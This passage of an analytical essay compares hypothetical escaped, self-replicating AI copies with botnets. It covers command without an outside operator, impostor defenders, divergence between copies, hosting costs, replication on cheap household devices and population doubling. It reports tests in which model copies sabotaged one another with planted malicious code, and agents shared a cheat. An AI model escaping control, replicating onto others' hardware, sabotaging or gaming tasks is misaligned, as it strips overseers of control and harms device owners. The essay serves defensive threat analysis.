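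This balance no longer holds if the copies know something the defenders don't. It also depends on who has the weights. Anyone can run an open-weight model, but the defenders would need a company's help to run its private model. If the copies had changed their weights since escaping, even the company could only roughly predict their behavior until somebody captured a changed copy.

An incomplete forecast would still be more useful to defenders than it was against Conficker, where one missed domain name could let the operators reach every version B bot switched on that day. If defenders correctly predicted the choice made by 60% of the AI copies, the 40% they missed would have chosen differently from that majority and might have chosen differently from one another.

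### Whom a copy would obey

A bot obeys any order with a valid signature and does not have to judge whether it is sensible. The operators of Conficker and GameOver Zeus could keep the secret signing key off the infected computers.

A rogue AI with no outside operator would have to keep any such key within its own population. If every copy held the same key, a defender who captured one copy could give orders to all of them. If only one copy held it, the others would lose their commander when that copy went down. If each copy had its own key, a signature would show which copy had sent a message, but not whether a defender had since taken control of that copy. Signatures kept botnets under a single command because the authority was a person outside the network, but they could not determine which copy of an AI the others should obey.

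The copies would therefore have to judge some messages by their content, and current models vary in how well they do this. Anthropic tested an agent that had to choose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could notice contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of two Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while the newer Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

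A defender posing as a copy could exploit this weakness. In a botnet, an impostor could pass on false addresses but could not forge a signed order. Among AI copies, an impostor might persuade the others to drop a plan or distrust one another. It could also run the same model, so the copies could not verify a sender by how its messages sounded.

The scout result may exaggerate the opportunity, because nobody had told the agent that a source might be unreliable. An AI that knew people were hunting it would have reason to expect impostors. But more suspicion would also make honest copies less useful to one another. Anthropic tested groups of four agents, dividing the facts that pointed to the right answer among the members. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every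 time. Even without impostors, groups failed because members did not share what only they knew, or did not persist once the others seemed to agree.

### When copies stop being alike

Copies of a model can start to behave differently even if their weights never change, and some can refuse to take part at all. In the Palisade experiments, the largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs at the first step, none of 114 at the second and 327 of 421 at the third, often on the grounds that the break-in was unauthorised. The prompts and targets varied, so the runs were not exact repeats.

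Different instructions can turn copies against one another. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to translate a program, each into a different programming language. At first, no copy knew the others existed. The copies soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, stopped one another's programs and planted malicious code disguised as another copy's work.

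Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one copy forcing the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, and in some of these one copy first won by force and then gave up its advantage. Copies that made peace often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

This shows that copies with identical weights can still conflict, but the researchers had written the conflict into the copies' instructions. Copies of a rogue AI would probably start with the same prompt, as the copies did in the chain across four machines. Their contexts would then diverge as they encountered different computers, defenders and failures. It is unknown how quickly this would lead to open conflict.

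Retraining could divide the copies further, though this is an inference that has not been tested directly. A copy that adjusted its weights after its own experiences would no longer be quite the same model as the others. Both the defenders and the other copies might then find its choices harder to predict. If retraining changed its goals, the other copies might have as much reason as the defenders to oppose it.

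Old and new versions of the Sality botnet could not exchange orders. Copies of a rogue AI could have a harder version of this problem if their goals diverged. The AI might be able to replace older copies with newer ones, but a copy whose goals had changed might refuse the replacement, whereas a bot installs any update its operator has signed.

Even moving to cheaper hardware could make the copies less alike. Air and colleagues suggest that a capable AI might train a smaller model to imitate it, or put another model in its place. Under Pan and colleagues' definition, neither would be a true copy unless it had the same functionality as the original. The smaller model could run on more computers, but there would be no guarantee that it would make the same choices as the original.

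### Where the copies could run

A bot uses so little of the computer it infects that almost any home machine will do, but a capable language model needs far more. The weights of the largest model in the Palisade tests take up about 119 gigabytes, and the smaller models still need a powerful data-centre chip or a top-end consumer one. At the rates Air and colleagues give, renting enough machines for 1,000 copies of Qwen3.6-27B would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. GameOver Zeus's operators stole more than that on an average day, so the price alone would not rule out running that many copies.

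Hosting may still be a weak point. The companies that rent out such machines know which ones they own, can see who pays for them and can switch them off. An AI that broke into machines instead would be using expensive chips that their owners have reason to monitor. Air and colleagues list large file transfers and unusual chip use among the signs that a copy is running. They also note that only a small share of internet-connected servers have suitable chips, so defenders would have fewer places to search than they had with Storm or Conficker.

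This advantage may not last. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested small models on cheap household devices for Anthropic. A model with 9 billion weights got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. A larger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

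The devices run language models slowly. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) summarises a test in which 15 linked Android television boxes, at about $55 each, ran a model with 26 billion weights. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, a thousand tokens take about 43 minutes.

Saxton also reports that GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials, but the researchers had left a way into the devices that required no password. They regard the result as an upper limit and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

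The Kimwolf botnet alone accounted for 1.83 million addresses in one day. If each address were one such box, and 15 boxes could run one copy, the botnet could run about 122,000 copies. This estimate is much too high, because the boxes in the test were linked directly to one another, while Kimwolf's were in homes around the world with slower connections between them. But with so many boxes available, a shortage of data-centre chips would not protect defenders for good.

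Zhou and Freeman expect the number of such copies to double in a matter of days. If it doubled every four days, one copy would become about a thousand in 40 days, provided it did not run out of vulnerable devices. Defenders would have to remove half of the copies every four days to keep the number level. At the rate measured for Conficker in the median country, owners would remove about 5% in 40 days, and owners of television boxes are unlikely to be quicker.

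Zhou and Freeman recommend making devices harder to infect. But they also advise people to prepare for a world in which such replicators are "here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). The warning applies whether or not the copies obey one command, since separate copies could spread just as widely.

### How much unity the copies would need

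On a hopeful reading, a scattered rogue AI would be weaker than one would expect from the number of its copies. The copies would have no outside authority to settle disputes, impostors could mislead them, and their different contexts would gradually make them diverge. They might share a network but pursue different plans, as the groups behind GameOver Zeus did. Defenders could then study and remove each copy without having to defeat the others at the same time.

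But disunity would not make the copies harmless. Srizbi's operators divided command of their bots, yet the botnet may have sent 60% of the world's spam at its peak. Much of an attacker's work splits easily into independent jobs. In one of Anthropic's tests, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws, while other agents worked alone on assigned parts of the same projects. In the parts that both groups searched, they found flaws at a comparable rate per unit of computing. Copies doing this kind of work may gain little from a commander.

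Copies would need to coordinate more closely on jobs whose parts depend on one another. Anthropic had groups of agents build a game for 12 hours, and even groups with an appointed chief executive produced poor games. Some of the newer models avoided conflicts mainly by not working on one another's files. Only the newest model in that test, Sonnet 5, shared much of its work and still got most of it accepted into the common program.

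One worry is that the lack of a commander makes a rogue AI harder to stop. Kelihos stayed down after police arrested its operator, and Conficker's operators abandoned a botnet they could still partly control. A population of AI copies might include nobody whose arrest or change of mind would end the activity. Air and colleagues write that "there is no single off switch" once an agent has left its original infrastructure and started replicating.

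Governments might not know at first whether they were dealing with one adversary. In a 2025 RAND exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that the participants identified attribution, or establishing who was behind the attack, as a key need. If the copies had begun to differ, investigators would also have to work out whether they faced one escaped AI, several, or a person using AI tools. A truce or warning that worked on one copy might have no effect on the others.

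Shared training could make copies of a rogue AI either close allies or evenly matched rivals, depending largely on their goals. If they are all pursuing the same result in the world, it makes little difference to that goal which copy gets the computer or does the work. But if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, their identical weights give them all the same reason to compete for hardware.

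Two results from 2026 fit this distinction. In the Hugging Face incident, a cheat that one agent found was useful to all the others, and they cooperated on a large scale. In Anthropic's programming test, only one language could win, and copies of the same model sabotaged one another. Both groups were pursuing tasks that people had given them, so neither result shows what an escaped AI would want. But they suggest that copies would cooperate most readily when one copy's success was also a success for the others. The high rate of truces with Mythos 5 suggests that even copies with conflicting tasks are getting better at ending disputes, so defenders should not count on future copies fighting as much as those of early 2026 did.
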